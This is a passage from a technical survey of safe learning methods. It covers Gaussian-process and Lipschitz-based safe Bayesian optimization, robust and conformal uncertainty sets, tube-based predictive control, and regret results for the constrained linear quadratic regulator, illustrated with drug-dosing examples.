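Using the correct norm removed the violations, but almost a third of the runs then failed to start. Doubling the norm bound for extra safety prevented more than two thirds of the runs from starting. The valid radius produced no violations in a million runs, which is far more cautious than a 1 per cent failure rate requires. These drawbacks help to explain why practitioners prefer a constant, but they do not make the constant safe.

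These functions are synthetic, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real robots will fail. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well in applications, but conclude that in practice it produces cautious behaviour and does not strictly enforce safety. Tuning the constant by trial and error would not restore the guarantee, because the trials themselves could be unsafe.

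B is also hard to find. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable bound on the RKHS norm from the knowledge they normally have. The linear model's S is easier to judge because it bounds the effect of a unit change in the action.

### Relying on the slope alone

Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), the last method in the table, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing what to try but not for deciding what is safe. It assumes that the noise in a reading is never larger than E and that the slope of the function is never steeper than L. If action xₛ gave the cost reading zₛ, then x is safe when

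zₛ + E + L·(distance from xₛ to x) ≤ b.

The proof is that the true cost of xₛ is at most zₛ + E, and moving from xₛ to x adds at most L times the distance between them. If both assumptions hold, every action is safe with certainty, not just with high probability. The radius β now affects only exploration, so users can set it to 2 or change it during a run without affecting safety.

In the squared-toxicity example, an exact reading of 0.25 at half a unit with E = 0.02 again certifies doses up to 0.565. LoSBO does not average its readings, so repeating the measurement helps only if a reading is unusually low. For example, noise of −0.02 would give a reading of 0.23, and adding E would give the true toxicity of 0.25. An ellipsoid or a Gaussian process reduces its error allowance with every repetition, so LoSBO's set is smaller than theirs when the noise bound is wide and data are plentiful.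 It can be larger when a valid β is very large, as in the table.

Doubling the noise bound E prevents false alarms. With the exact bound, an action right at the limit is safe on average but can still produce a reading above the limit, which might trigger an emergency stop. With twice the bound, every action certified beyond the seed also produces a reading within the limit. Fiedler and colleagues used the doubled value in their comparison, so LoSBO's good performance did not depend on a tight noise allowance.

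LoSBO had a reliable slope limit in the comparison because Fiedler and colleagues measured the slope of each test function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent. This is impossible when the function is unknown. If someone in the example believed that L was 0.8, they would certify 0.66 units as safe after the first reading, though the true toxicity there is 0.44. Estimating L from data does not solve the problem under hard enforcement, because the learner needs safe actions before it can collect the data.

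Fiedler and colleagues defend the slope limit on the grounds that an expert can check it, for example from physics or a detailed simulation. A drug researcher may be able to say how much toxicity could rise with an extra tenth of a unit, but is unlikely to know the RKHS norm of the dose–response curve. A single L for the whole action set is still needlessly conservative if the cost is steep in only part of it. In the example, the slope is 1 at half a unit and reaches 2 only at a full unit, a dose the learner will never try.

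LoSBO has not been proven to eventually explore everything it safely can, and it may get stuck on some functions. Like SafeOpt, it needs a finite grid of actions. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions require a million points and six require a trillion. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching separately within the ball of safe actions around each past action. It was tested in up to ten dimensions, but in the higher-dimensional tests it was compared only with random search.

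### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that a slope limit can be as hard to find as an RKHS norm. Their algorithm estimates B during the run. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, up to noise, and computes their norms. It then uses a high value among these norms as its estimate of B, discarding at most the largest 80 or so. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only make the algorithm more cautious.

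The user sets three error probabilities: γ for underestimating the norm, δ for the noise and κ for an unrepresentative sample of random functions. With confidence 1 − κ, the learner stays safe in all rounds with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). The experiments used γ = 0.1 and δ = κ = 0.01, which guarantees a safety probability of only 89 per cent. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate fell below the true norm for two, a rate of 1 per cent compared with the 10 per cent that γ = 0.1 allows.

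The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the true function, so their method in effect places a prior on it. This replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a family of functions. The estimate can improve with data, but the guarantee does not cover a cost function much rougher than the random ones.

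In one test where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt broke the limit with B = 1 and failed to find the best action in the time available with B = 25. The new algorithm found the best action and stayed safe. It also stayed safe in six simulated control tasks with up to eight adjustable parameters and in 30 rounds of tuning a real pendulum. Part of its advantage in the larger tasks comes from working in small regions around past actions, which allows finer grids and smaller norms.

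Gaussian processes remain the usual model for such problems. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026), a common approach is to model both the objective and the constraint with Gaussian processes and to evaluate only points that are very likely to be safe.

### Uncertainty sets that do not contain the parameter

The methods so far assume a fixed cost function, so an error in the estimate persists from one round to the next. Robust optimisation often deals with parameters that take new random values after each decision, such as share returns or customer demand. An uncertainty set can then protect a constraint even if the set rarely contains the parameters, as in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's portfolio of shares.

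*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) requires that any action satisfying the constraint for every vector in the set also satisfy it for the random vector with probability at least 1 − ε, which is a weaker condition than coverage. For a given action x, only the part of the random error that changes the cost of x affects the constraint, so the error can be large in all other directions.

Suppose the toxicities of 100 drugs vary between patients around known means, with independent standard normal errors. To keep a treatment safe with 95 per cent probability, the doctor can use a ball of radius 1.645 around the means. The error vector is typically about 10 long, so this ball almost never contains it. A ball that contains it 95 per cent of the time needs a radius of 11.15, which makes the error allowance almost seven times as large. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization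 under Uncertainty* (2019) shows that the radius needed for coverage grows like the square root of the number of dimensions.

The smaller ball works because the next patient's errors are independent of the treatment, even if the doctor chose it after studying earlier patients. As explained earlier, a safe bandit learner lacks this protection against errors in its estimate of the mean vector. If toxicities vary between patients and their means are unknown as well, the learner needs both allowances. With independent normal variation of known covariance Σ, it could use

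âᵀx + β·w(x) + 1.645·√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b.

As long as the confidence ellipsoid contains the mean vector, each patient then stays within the limit with probability at least 95 per cent.

"The Price of Robustness" (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) examines how much performance a planner gives up for this kind of protection. The set limits the error in each coefficient, and the planner guards against at most Γ coefficients being at their worst at the same time. With Γ = 0, the planner ignores uncertainty. When Γ equals the number of coefficients, the set becomes the box from earlier. The planner can solve the resulting problem as a linear program, without the ellipsoid's cone constraint.

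With 100 independent errors that have symmetric distributions, a planner can set Γ to about 30, preparing for 30 bad coefficients instead of 100, and still be safe with a probability of at least 99 per cent. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives a safety probability of at least 1 − e^(−Ω²/2) for an ellipsoid of radius Ω scaled to the largest possible errors, and this bound reaches 99 per cent at Ω = 3.03. The set of Bertsimas and Sim contains the part of this ellipsoid inside the box if Γ is at least Ω√100, or about 30. That part is enough for the same guarantee because errors can never leave the box.

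Suppose a treatment combines 100 drugs equally, with each contributing 0.003 to the expected toxicity and at most 0.001 more. The expected total is 0.3 and the limit is 0.4, so a planner who ignored the errors could scale the treatment up by a factor of 1.33. With the box, the planner must allow for a total of 0.4 and cannot increase the dose, which is then a quarter lower than if the errors were ignored. With Γ = 30, the planner allows for 0.33 and can scale up by a factor of 1.21, which gives a dose 9 per cent lower than if the errors were ignored. The ellipsoid gives practically the same result for this mixture. But if the treatment used only one drug, the ellipsoid would allow for three times the largest possible error, while the other two sets would allow for exactly the largest error.

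The 99 per cent guarantee applies to each new draw of the toxicities, not to a whole trial.

### Calibrating on past errors

Conformal prediction derives an error allowance from a model's past mistakes. Suppose any model at all predicts the toxicity readings of 99 patients whose data it did not use for fitting. The learner records how far each reading exceeded its prediction, sorts these errors and takes the 95th smallest, q. It then approves a dose for the next patient if

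predicted toxicity + q ≤ b.

The guarantee requires the 100 patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (setting ties aside). It exceeds q only if it is among the five largest, which happens with probability 5 per cent. This holds even for small samples and bad models. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) notes that it holds even when the model is linear and the data follow a cubic curve. A bad model makes large errors, so its q is large. Stricter guarantees need more calibration patients. A failure rate of 5 per cent needs at least 19, and a rate of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999.

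This guarantee covers the next reading, including its noise, but only on average over patients and calibration samples, not for a particular dose or type of patient. Suppose the learner approves a full dose for only a fifth of patients and gives the rest a dose known to be safe. All the failures could fall within that fifth, so up to a quarter of the approved full doses might exceed the limit even though the overall failure rate is 5 per cent.

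In this basic form, q is the same for every action. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 and near-perfect predictions, q is about 1.645. The ten-dimensional ellipsoid from earlier has a radius of 8.22, so its allowance is larger than q for actions of width above 0.2 and smaller for the rest. As data accumulate, the ellipsoid's allowance for the mean shrinks towards zero, while q must still allow for noise. The conformal set may therefore be larger early on and smaller later. However, the ellipsoid's guarantee covers all rounds.

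A learner that chooses its own actions soon breaks exchangeability. If all the calibration patients in the squared-toxicity example receive half a unit, a linear model predicts their toxicity correctly, and q might be 0.02. For 0.75 units the model predicts 0.375, so the learner approves a dose with a true toxicity of 0.5625. The past errors were small because nobody had received a dose at which the linear model fails. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* uses the term "feedback covariate shift" for this kind of gap between the learner's new actions and its existing data.

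Reweighting the past errors can correct for a known shift. If 20 of the 99 patients had received 0.6 units at random and the new rule gives everyone that dose, the learner can use those 20 errors and ignore the other 79, though 20 is barely enough for a 5 per cent failure rate. Reweighting cannot help with 0.75 units, because no past patient received that dose. If the learner uses the calibration errors to decide what to try next, the new action depends on those errors, so a simple correction for the mix of doses is no longer enough.

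*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) uses conformal intervals when a new policy must not do worse than an existing one. If a patient receives a new treatment, for example, the learner cannot observe how the old one would have worked and has to estimate that outcome. The method aims to keep the violation rate at or below a level the user sets, and the paper adapts the intervals to several kinds of covariate shift. Because the method permits some violations, it does not replace hard enforcement.

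### The methods side by side

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Computation | Main source of conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ellipsoid | linear cost, bounds on noise and on the length of a | all rounds, probability 1 − δ | cone constraint | one radius for all directions and rounds |
| Gaussian process, valid radius | bounds on RKHS norm and noise, safe seed | all rounds, probability 1 − δ | matrix algebra, often on a grid | loose norm bound |
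| Gaussian process, hand-set radius | radius happens to be large enough | none | as above | depends on the chosen radius |
| Slope limit (LoSBO) | bounds on slope and noise, safe seed | all rounds, with certainty | distances to past actions | steepest slope applied everywhere, no averaging of readings |
| Norm estimated from data | cost resembles the random functions, safe seed | all rounds, probability (1 − γ)(1 − δ), with confidence 1 − κ | 1,000 random functions per estimate | high estimate of the norm |
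| Uncertainty set without coverage | new random parameters after each decision | each draw, probability 1 − ε | linear program or cone constraint | protection against unfavourable distributions |
| Conformal calibration | new case exchangeable with past cases | next reading, probability 1 − α on average | sorting past errors | room for noise in every reading |

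## Safe sets in control, where errors build up over time

In a bandit, today's dose has no effect on tomorrow's patient. But if the same patient receives a dose every day, part of each dose is still in the blood when the next one arrives, so an error in today's plan changes tomorrow's starting point. Control theory deals with such problems. Write s for the state, here the drug concentration in the blood, and u for the input, here the dose. In the simplest model, the state changes according to

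sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + B·uₜ + εₜ,

where A is the fraction of the drug that remains after a day, B is the rise in concentration per unit of dose, and ε is noise. With several state variables or inputs, A and B are matrices.

The learner knows the limits on the state and the input but not A and B. For a single state variable and one time step, the earlier construction still works. If x is the pair (s, u) and a is the pair (A, B), the expected next state is aᵀx, and each new state is a noisy measurement of aᵀx. The learner can estimate a by least squares and allow only inputs u with âᵀx + β·w(x) ≤ b. It can choose only u, because s results from earlier inputs.

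A safe set in control must exclude states from which no sequence of inputs can keep the system within its limit, even if those states are within the limit themselves. Suppose a balancing robot's lean grows by half in each step, its motor can reduce the lean by at most 1 unit per step, and the robot falls over when the lean exceeds 5. From a lean of 3, full power leads to 3.5, then 4.25, then 5.375. The first two of these are within the limit, but the robot will fall whatever the motor does. The motor can keep the robot from falling indefinitely only if the lean starts at 2 or less. If the learner knows only that the growth factor is between 1.4 and 1.6, it must allow for 1.6, which lowers that threshold to 1.67.

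### Three days of dosing

Suppose the learner estimates that A, the fraction of the drug that remains after a day, is 0.8, but can only be sure that it is between 0.7 and 0.9. The learner knows that B = 1 and that the noise is at most 0.05 in either direction. The concentration starts at 1 and must not exceed 2, and the plan is to give 0.4 units every day.

| Day | Prediction from the estimate | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Tightened limit for the prediction |
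|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.050 | 1.350 | 1.850 |
| 2 | 1.360 | 1.085 | 1.665 | 1.695 |
| 3 | 1.488 | 1.110 | 1.949 | 1.540 |

The largest amount e by which the true concentration can exceed the prediction ŝ grows from 0.15 to 0.46, according to

eₜ₊₁ = 0.9·eₜ + 0.1·ŝₜ + 0.05.

The first term is the part of the old error that carries over, the second is the new error from not knowing A, and the third is new noise. To keep the true concentration at or below 2, the learner must keep its prediction at or below 2 − e, which is called constraint tightening. The plan meets this limit for three days but fails on the fourth, when the concentration could reach 2.20 although the prediction is 1.59.

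Computing the range one day at a time treats A as if it could change from day to day, although it is fixed. This makes no difference here, because 0.9 is the worst value every day. With several state variables, the worst matrix can change from step to step, and the predicted region then contains states that no single matrix could produce.

### Tubes around a planned path

The table assumes that the learner fixes all the doses in advance. If it measures the concentration every day, it can correct the plan. Suppose it cuts the dose by 0.5 units for each unit of concentration above the prediction, and raises it by the same amount for each unit below. Then at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 of each day's error carries over to the next. The largest errors on the three days become 0.15, 0.23 and 0.28, and the tightened limit on day three rises from 1.54 to 1.72.

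Robust tube predictive control uses this idea. The controller uses its estimate to plan a path several steps ahead and surrounds the path with a tube that contains every deviation possible under the feedback rule. It tightens each limit by the width of the tube, applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. The planned input must also stay far enough inside its limits to leave room for the feedback correction. If the pump in the example can deliver at most 0.5 units and the correction may add up to 0.115, the planned third dose can be at most 0.385.

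A simple tube has the same width at every step, and an engineer can compute it by treating the model error as additional noise. The concentration is at most 2 and A is wrong by at most 0.1, so the model error adds at most 0.2 to the noise of 0.05, for a total of 0.25. Under the estimated model, each step multiplies a deviation by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The tube therefore extends 0.25/(1 − 0.3) = 0.357 to either side of the path.

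Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, describe this treatment of model error as common in predictive control. They point out that, counterintuitively, a looser limit makes the tube wider, because the extra noise depends on how far the limits allow the state to go. If the permitted concentration rises from 2 to 4, the tube extends 0.643 instead of 0.357 to either side. The largest planned dose then falls from 0.32 to 0.18 units, even if the concentration never comes near 4. Their own method computes the extra noise from the actual noise instead of the limits. Its tightening depends on how far from the target the system starts, but not on the size of the permitted region.

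### Ellipsoids of possible states

With several state variables, the range of possible states becomes a region. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) encloses this region in an ellipsoid, which contains possible states instead of possible parameters. The system can be nonlinear. An engineer supplies an approximate model, and a Gaussian process learns the model's error.

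To predict one step ahead, the method approximates the model by a linear one around the ellipsoid's centre, and this linear model maps the ellipsoid to another ellipsoid. The method then builds a second ellipsoid to cover the remaining error, which consists of the Gaussian process's error allowance at the centre and the amount by which the true system can depart from the linear model elsewhere in the original ellipsoid. The sum of these two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the method encloses it in a new one.

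Each enclosure adds states that the system cannot reach. For example, the error allowances for n state variables form a box, and the ellipsoid around that box is √n times as wide along each axis. The allowance for the model's curvature grows with the square of the ellipsoid's size, so a large ellipsoid grows faster. Koller and colleagues warn that the ellipsoids quickly become unreasonably large if the plan ignores future corrections. Their method therefore includes a feedback rule that contracts the ellipsoids, as tube methods do.

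To check a limit hᵀs ≤ b for every state in an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q, the controller tests whether

hᵀp + √(hᵀQh) ≤ b.

This is the same worst-case formula as for the conservative safe set, with Q in place of β²V⁻¹.

The algorithm, SafeMPC, also guarantees a safe continuation by requiring the last ellipsoid of each plan to lie inside a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe forever. SafeMPC applies the first step of the plan and then searches for a new plan. If it finds none, it follows the rest of the old one and then switches to the backup controller. If β is valid, the system stays safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

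This requirement limits the planning horizon. A short horizon keeps the system close to the backup region, because it must be able to return within a few steps, but over a long horizon the last ellipsoid may grow too large to fit inside that region. If the backup region in the dosing example were 0.7 wide, a three-day plan with fixed doses would not fit, because its final range is 0.84 wide. With feedback, the final range is 0.56 wide, so the plan would fit.

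In simulations of an inverted pendulum, Koller and colleagues tested horizons of one to five steps. With a one-step horizon, the learner explored only near the backup region, and the information it gained soon levelled off. Four steps gave the best results, while five made the learner too cautious. Longer horizons did worse early on but improved as the model did, so the best horizon depends on how much the learner already knows. The simulations do not test the guarantee, because β was set to 2 by hand.

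Koller and colleagues also let the controller plan a second path for performance, which must share its first input with the safe plan but need not return to the backup region. Except at a horizon of one step, the second path improved exploration, because the safe plan no longer had to serve both safety and performance.

### Why a norm ball costs so much in control

Many proofs in control describe the model error by a norm ball, which limits the distance between the estimate and the true matrices but ignores the direction of the error. Norms are convenient because predicting several steps ahead involves multiplying matrices, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. But to contain an ellipsoid, the ball must extend as far in every direction as the ellipsoid does along its longest axis.

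The safe set is especially conservative when a feedback rule has produced the data. Let s now be the difference between the concentration and a target, and let u be the change from the usual dose. If the learner always chooses u = −0.5s, every pair (s, u) lies on the same line. The data then determine A − 0.5B precisely but provide almost no information about A and B separately. The same problem arose with the patients who all received equal mixtures of two drugs.

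It helps if the learner adds small random changes to its doses. Suppose the squares of these changes average 0.01 and s² averages 1 over 100 days. If we ignore the penalty λ, the pair (1, −0.5), which follows the old rule, has a width of 0.10. The smallest upright box around the ellipsoid raises this to 1.01, and the smallest ball raises it to 1.25. With the ball, the learner would need an error allowance more than 12 times as large as with the ellipsoid, even for the rule it has been following.

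### Learning the constrained regulator

Most regret results in this area concern the linear quadratic regulator. Each step has cost q·s² + r·u², so the controller should keep the state s near its target of zero without using large inputs u. For example, a heating system should keep a room near the desired temperature without using much energy. If the system is known and there are no limits on the state or input, the best rule is u = −Ks, and there is a formula for K.

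The constrained regulator adds linear limits on the state and the input. Li, Das and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* that, with these limits, the best rule cannot be computed efficiently in general, even for a known system. Researchers therefore compare the learner with the best rule of a simpler kind, usually a linear rule that satisfies the limits. Regret is the learner's total extra cost relative to that rule.

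The learner also needs prior knowledge that plays the role of the known safe action in a bandit. Dean and colleagues assume initial estimates of A and B with error bounds, and state that safety could not be guaranteed without them. Under the rule u = −Ks, the limits are also not convex in K, a difficulty that bandits don't have. This is because a disturbance still affects the state k steps later through the k-th power of A − BK. Dean and colleagues therefore optimise the responses of the state and the input to each past disturbance. The state is linear in these responses, which makes the limits convex, and the controller can be recovered from the responses.

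The learner adds bounded random noise to the inputs of a safe controller, estimates A and B by least squares, and then designs a final controller. One part of the final controller's extra cost shrinks like 1/√N after N learning steps, and the other comes from satisfying the tightened limits. This second part disappears once the model errors are small enough if the best controller leaves some slack, but if the best controller touches a limit, this part stays positive for any error above zero. The slack has a similar effect to the safety gap in Safe-LUCB.

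In a simulated system with a position and a velocity, control was nearly optimal when the model errors were 0.03 or less, but no controller met the tightened limits when the errors were 0.05 or more. The loss from caution therefore depended mostly on whether any safe controller existed.

Li, Das and colleagues improve the controller while the system runs, without restarting it. They assume that the noise has a known bound, that the initial uncertainty is small, and that some linear rule satisfies the limits with slack. At each step, the input is a weighted sum of recent disturbances, which the learner reconstructs from its estimated model. Their uncertainty set is a ball around the least-squares estimate in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Using this norm instead of the usual operator norm multiplies the error bound by √n, where n is the number of state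 variables.

The algorithm tightens the state limits to allow for errors in the model, the random noise it adds to explore, disturbances too old to appear in the weighted sum, and changes of policy. Switching between two policies that are each safe on their own can break a limit, because the state still carries the effects of the old policy when the new one takes over. The algorithm therefore changes its policy gradually, passing through an intermediate policy that is safe under both the old and the new estimates.

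The algorithm runs in episodes, each twice as long as the last, and explores for about T^(2/3) steps in an episode of length T. As in Safe-LUCB with a safety gap of zero, this balances the regret from exploring against the regret from the remaining error, and the total regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Exploring at every step with random inputs of size r would be worse, because the regret per step would be about r + 1/(r√T), which is at best of order T^(−1/4) and gives a total of order T^(3/4).

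### Reaching √T with one state variable

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, reduce the regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a system with one state variable and one input. This rate is the best possible in general, because a regulator with very loose limits behaves like one without limits, for which others have proved a lower bound of order √T.

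The limits apply to the expected next state, A·s + B·u. This is the constraint on aᵀx from the start of this section. If the noise is bounded, limiting the expected state is equivalent to limiting the actual state. For example, if the expected state must stay between −1 and 1 and the noise is at most 0.1 in magnitude, the actual state stays between −1.1 and 1.1. If the noise is Gaussian, no controller can keep the actual state within fixed limits forever, but a controller can still keep the expected state within them.

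Schiffer and Janson also use a stronger benchmark, the truncated linear controller. It plays u = −Ks unless the expected next state would cross a limit, in which case it uses the input that brings the expected next state exactly to that limit. An ordinary linear rule responds equally to deviations in both directions, so if a room may be three degrees too warm but only one degree too cold, the rule must satisfy the one-degree limit on both sides. With unbounded noise, the only safe linear rule is K = A/B, which is meant to cancel the whole deviation in one step, regardless of the control cost.

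The proof has two cases. If the limits rarely affect the best controller, the problem is close to the one without limits, where √T is already achievable. If they matter more, the truncation speeds up learning. A truncated controller is not a single straight line, so the learner can estimate A and B separately from the pairs (s, u) that the controller produces.

The first part of the series, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator: Generalized Baselines* (2024), covers a wider range of benchmarks. According to the 2025 paper's summary, it proves regret of order T^(2/3) for any class of controllers that meets certain abstract conditions, and of order √T if the noise can also take sufficiently large values. The 2025 paper shows that truncated linear controllers meet these conditions and, for these controllers, removes the noise requirement.

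### Choosing a covariance instead of an action

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with any number of state variables and inputs, but for a different kind of constraint. The noise is Gaussian with a known covariance W. In every round t, each limit, given by a known vector h and a number b, must satisfy

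P(hᵀxₜ ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ,

where xₜ again combines the state and the input, and δ is below ½.

Under a fixed linear rule, a stable system settles into a steady state in which x has mean zero and some covariance matrix Σ. The quantity hᵀx is then normal with variance hᵀΣh, so the constraint is equivalent to

hᵀΣh ≤ (b/q)²,

where q is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution. For b = 2 and δ = 0.05, q is 1.645 and the variance can be at most 1.48. The constraint is linear in Σ, as is the expected cost. The learner therefore chooses a covariance matrix and derives its inputs from it, using a linear rule plus random noise where needed.

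Not every matrix can be a steady-state covariance. For a single state variable with no input, the variance must equal A² times itself plus W. With A = 0.8 and W = 0.36, the variance is 1. Since the learner only has estimates of A and B, it relaxes this condition by an amount proportional to

tr(V⁻¹Σ),

the sum of the diagonal entries of V⁻¹Σ. This is the average of the squared width xᵀV⁻¹x in the steady state. The more uncertain the learner is about the states and inputs that Σ would produce, the more favourable it may assume the system to be. The covariance with the lowest cost under the relaxed condition is the optimistic target. Finding it is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem with an unknown matrix.

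The optimistic target may be unsafe. The pessimistic set contains the covariances that satisfy

hᵀΣh + μ·tr(V⁻¹Σ) ≤ ξ

for every limit, where μ scales the allowance for error and ξ is close to (b/q)². The algorithm adapts the scaling step of ROFUL and S-COLTS. It estimates the covariance that the system would have with no input, which by assumption is stable and satisfies the limits with slack. It then moves from the optimistic target towards this covariance until the mixture is in the pessimistic set. Suppose the left-hand side is 1.9 for the optimistic target, 0.8 for the safe covariance, and ξ = 1.5. Since the left-hand side is linear in Σ, the mixture can put a weight of 0.7/1.1, or about 64 per cent, on the optimistic target.

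The actual covariance follows the chosen one only if the policy changes slowly. The algorithm therefore looks for a new target only when the determinant of V has doubled, and then moves a small fraction of the way there in each round. It also uses readings only after a delay that grows like log T. The policy then doesn't depend on the recent noise, so the state is still normally distributed given the older data. The loss from scaling back is at most of order √T times the average squared width. The squared widths sum to only a logarithmic amount over the run, which gives the √T rate.

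The guarantee covers the actual state and input, including noise. Like Dragazis and Pacchiano's limit on the actual cost, it holds for each round separately, not for all rounds together. With one limit, a designer could set the failure probability δ to 0.05/T in each round to cover the whole run, but the constant in the regret bound grows with a power of 1/δ, so the theorem would no longer give a √T rate.

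The table leaves out logarithmic factors. Schiffer and Janson also attribute a regret of order T^(2/3) to the method of Dean and colleagues, but the bound described above is for the cost of the final controller.

| Work | System | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | several dimensions, bounded noise | state and input, for every possible disturbance | extra cost of the final controller of order 1/√N if the limits leave slack |
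| Li, Das and colleagues | several dimensions, bounded noise | state and input, for every possible disturbance | T^(2/3) against the best safe linear rule |
| Schiffer and Janson | one state and one input, sub-Gaussian noise | expected next state | √T against the best truncated linear rule |
| Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh | several dimensions, Gaussian noise | probability of at least 1 − δ for each limit and round | √T against the best linear rule under the same constraint |

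For constraints that must hold under every possible disturbance, the best rate the 2026 paper cites in several dimensions is still T^(2/3). The paper's own √T result shows that limits in every round do not by themselves rule out √T, but it does not show whether √T is achievable under these stricter constraints.

### Ruling out parameters one reading at a time

If the noise has a known bound, the learner doesn't need the least-squares ellipsoid. Set-membership estimation keeps every parameter value that could have produced the data with noise within the bound. In the dosing example, suppose the concentration goes from 1 to 1.17 after a dose of 0.4. The noise is at most 0.05, so A must be between 0.72 and 0.82. If another dose of 0.4 then leads to 1.38, A must also be between about 0.795 and 0.880. Only values from about 0.795 to 0.82 agree with both readings, so two days of data reduce the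 interval's width from 0.2 to about 0.025.

If the noise bound is correct, the set contains the true parameter with certainty, even when the noise is not random. The least-squares ellipsoid has a failure probability δ, but it can handle unbounded noise.

Set membership can also converge faster than least squares, which averages the noise and so has an error that shrinks like 1/√T. Set membership relies on extreme readings instead. A reading with noise close to the upper bound rules out almost all parameters on one side of the truth, and one with noise close to the lower bound does the same on the other side. For many distributions, the probability that the noise falls within a small distance of a bound is proportional to that distance, so after T readings the most extreme noise is typically within about 1/T of the bound.

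In the simplest case, the learner repeatedly measures a single unknown number, with noise spread evenly between −1 and 1. After 100 readings, the set of possible values is on average 0.040 wide, while the usual 95 per cent interval around the mean is about 0.23 wide. After 10,000 readings, the widths are 0.0004 and 0.023.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, prove the first convergence rate of this kind for linear control systems. Proving it is harder than in the simple example because each state depends on earlier noise. The noise must be independent over time and come arbitrarily close to the bound in both directions for every state variable, and the inputs must keep exploring all directions. With n state variables and m inputs, the diameter of the set is then at most of order

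n^(1.5)·(n + m)²/T,

up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding rate for least squares is √((n + m)/T). Set membership has the better dependence on T but a much worse dependence on the dimension. Li, Yu and colleagues suspect that the proof is to blame, because in simulation the set's size did not grow much faster with the dimension than that of the least-squares region.

The method is sensitive to the assumed noise bound. If the bound is too high, the set stops shrinking at a size that can be proportional to √n times the excess. In the simple example, assuming a bound of 1.1 instead of 1 leaves an interval at least 0.2 wide, however many readings the learner collects. A bound that is too low is more dangerous, because one large disturbance can remove the true parameter from the set. For Gaussian noise, which has no finite bound, the method does not converge.

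Li, Yu and colleagues propose a variant, UCB-SME, that learns the noise bound. It finds the parameter that minimizes the largest error on the past data and uses that error as an estimate of the bound. The estimate can never exceed the true bound, so UCB-SME adds a margin that shrinks over time. The resulting set contains the true parameter with high probability and still shrinks like 1/T, with an extra factor of √n.

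In simulations of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics, both versions gave smaller sets than the 90 per cent least-squares confidence regions, and these sets shrank faster. The noise was bounded in these tests, as set membership requires, and the least-squares regions came from general theorems whose constants can be loose. Li, Yu and colleagues also used the sets in a tube-based predictive controller for a tracking task. With set membership, its performance soon matched that of a controller given the true system model, but it took longer to do so with the least-squares regions.

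Set membership requires more computation as data accumulate because every reading adds linear constraints, while least squares only updates V and the estimate. Researchers have proposed approximations that limit the number of constraints, but Li, Yu and colleagues note that their convergence rates are unknown.
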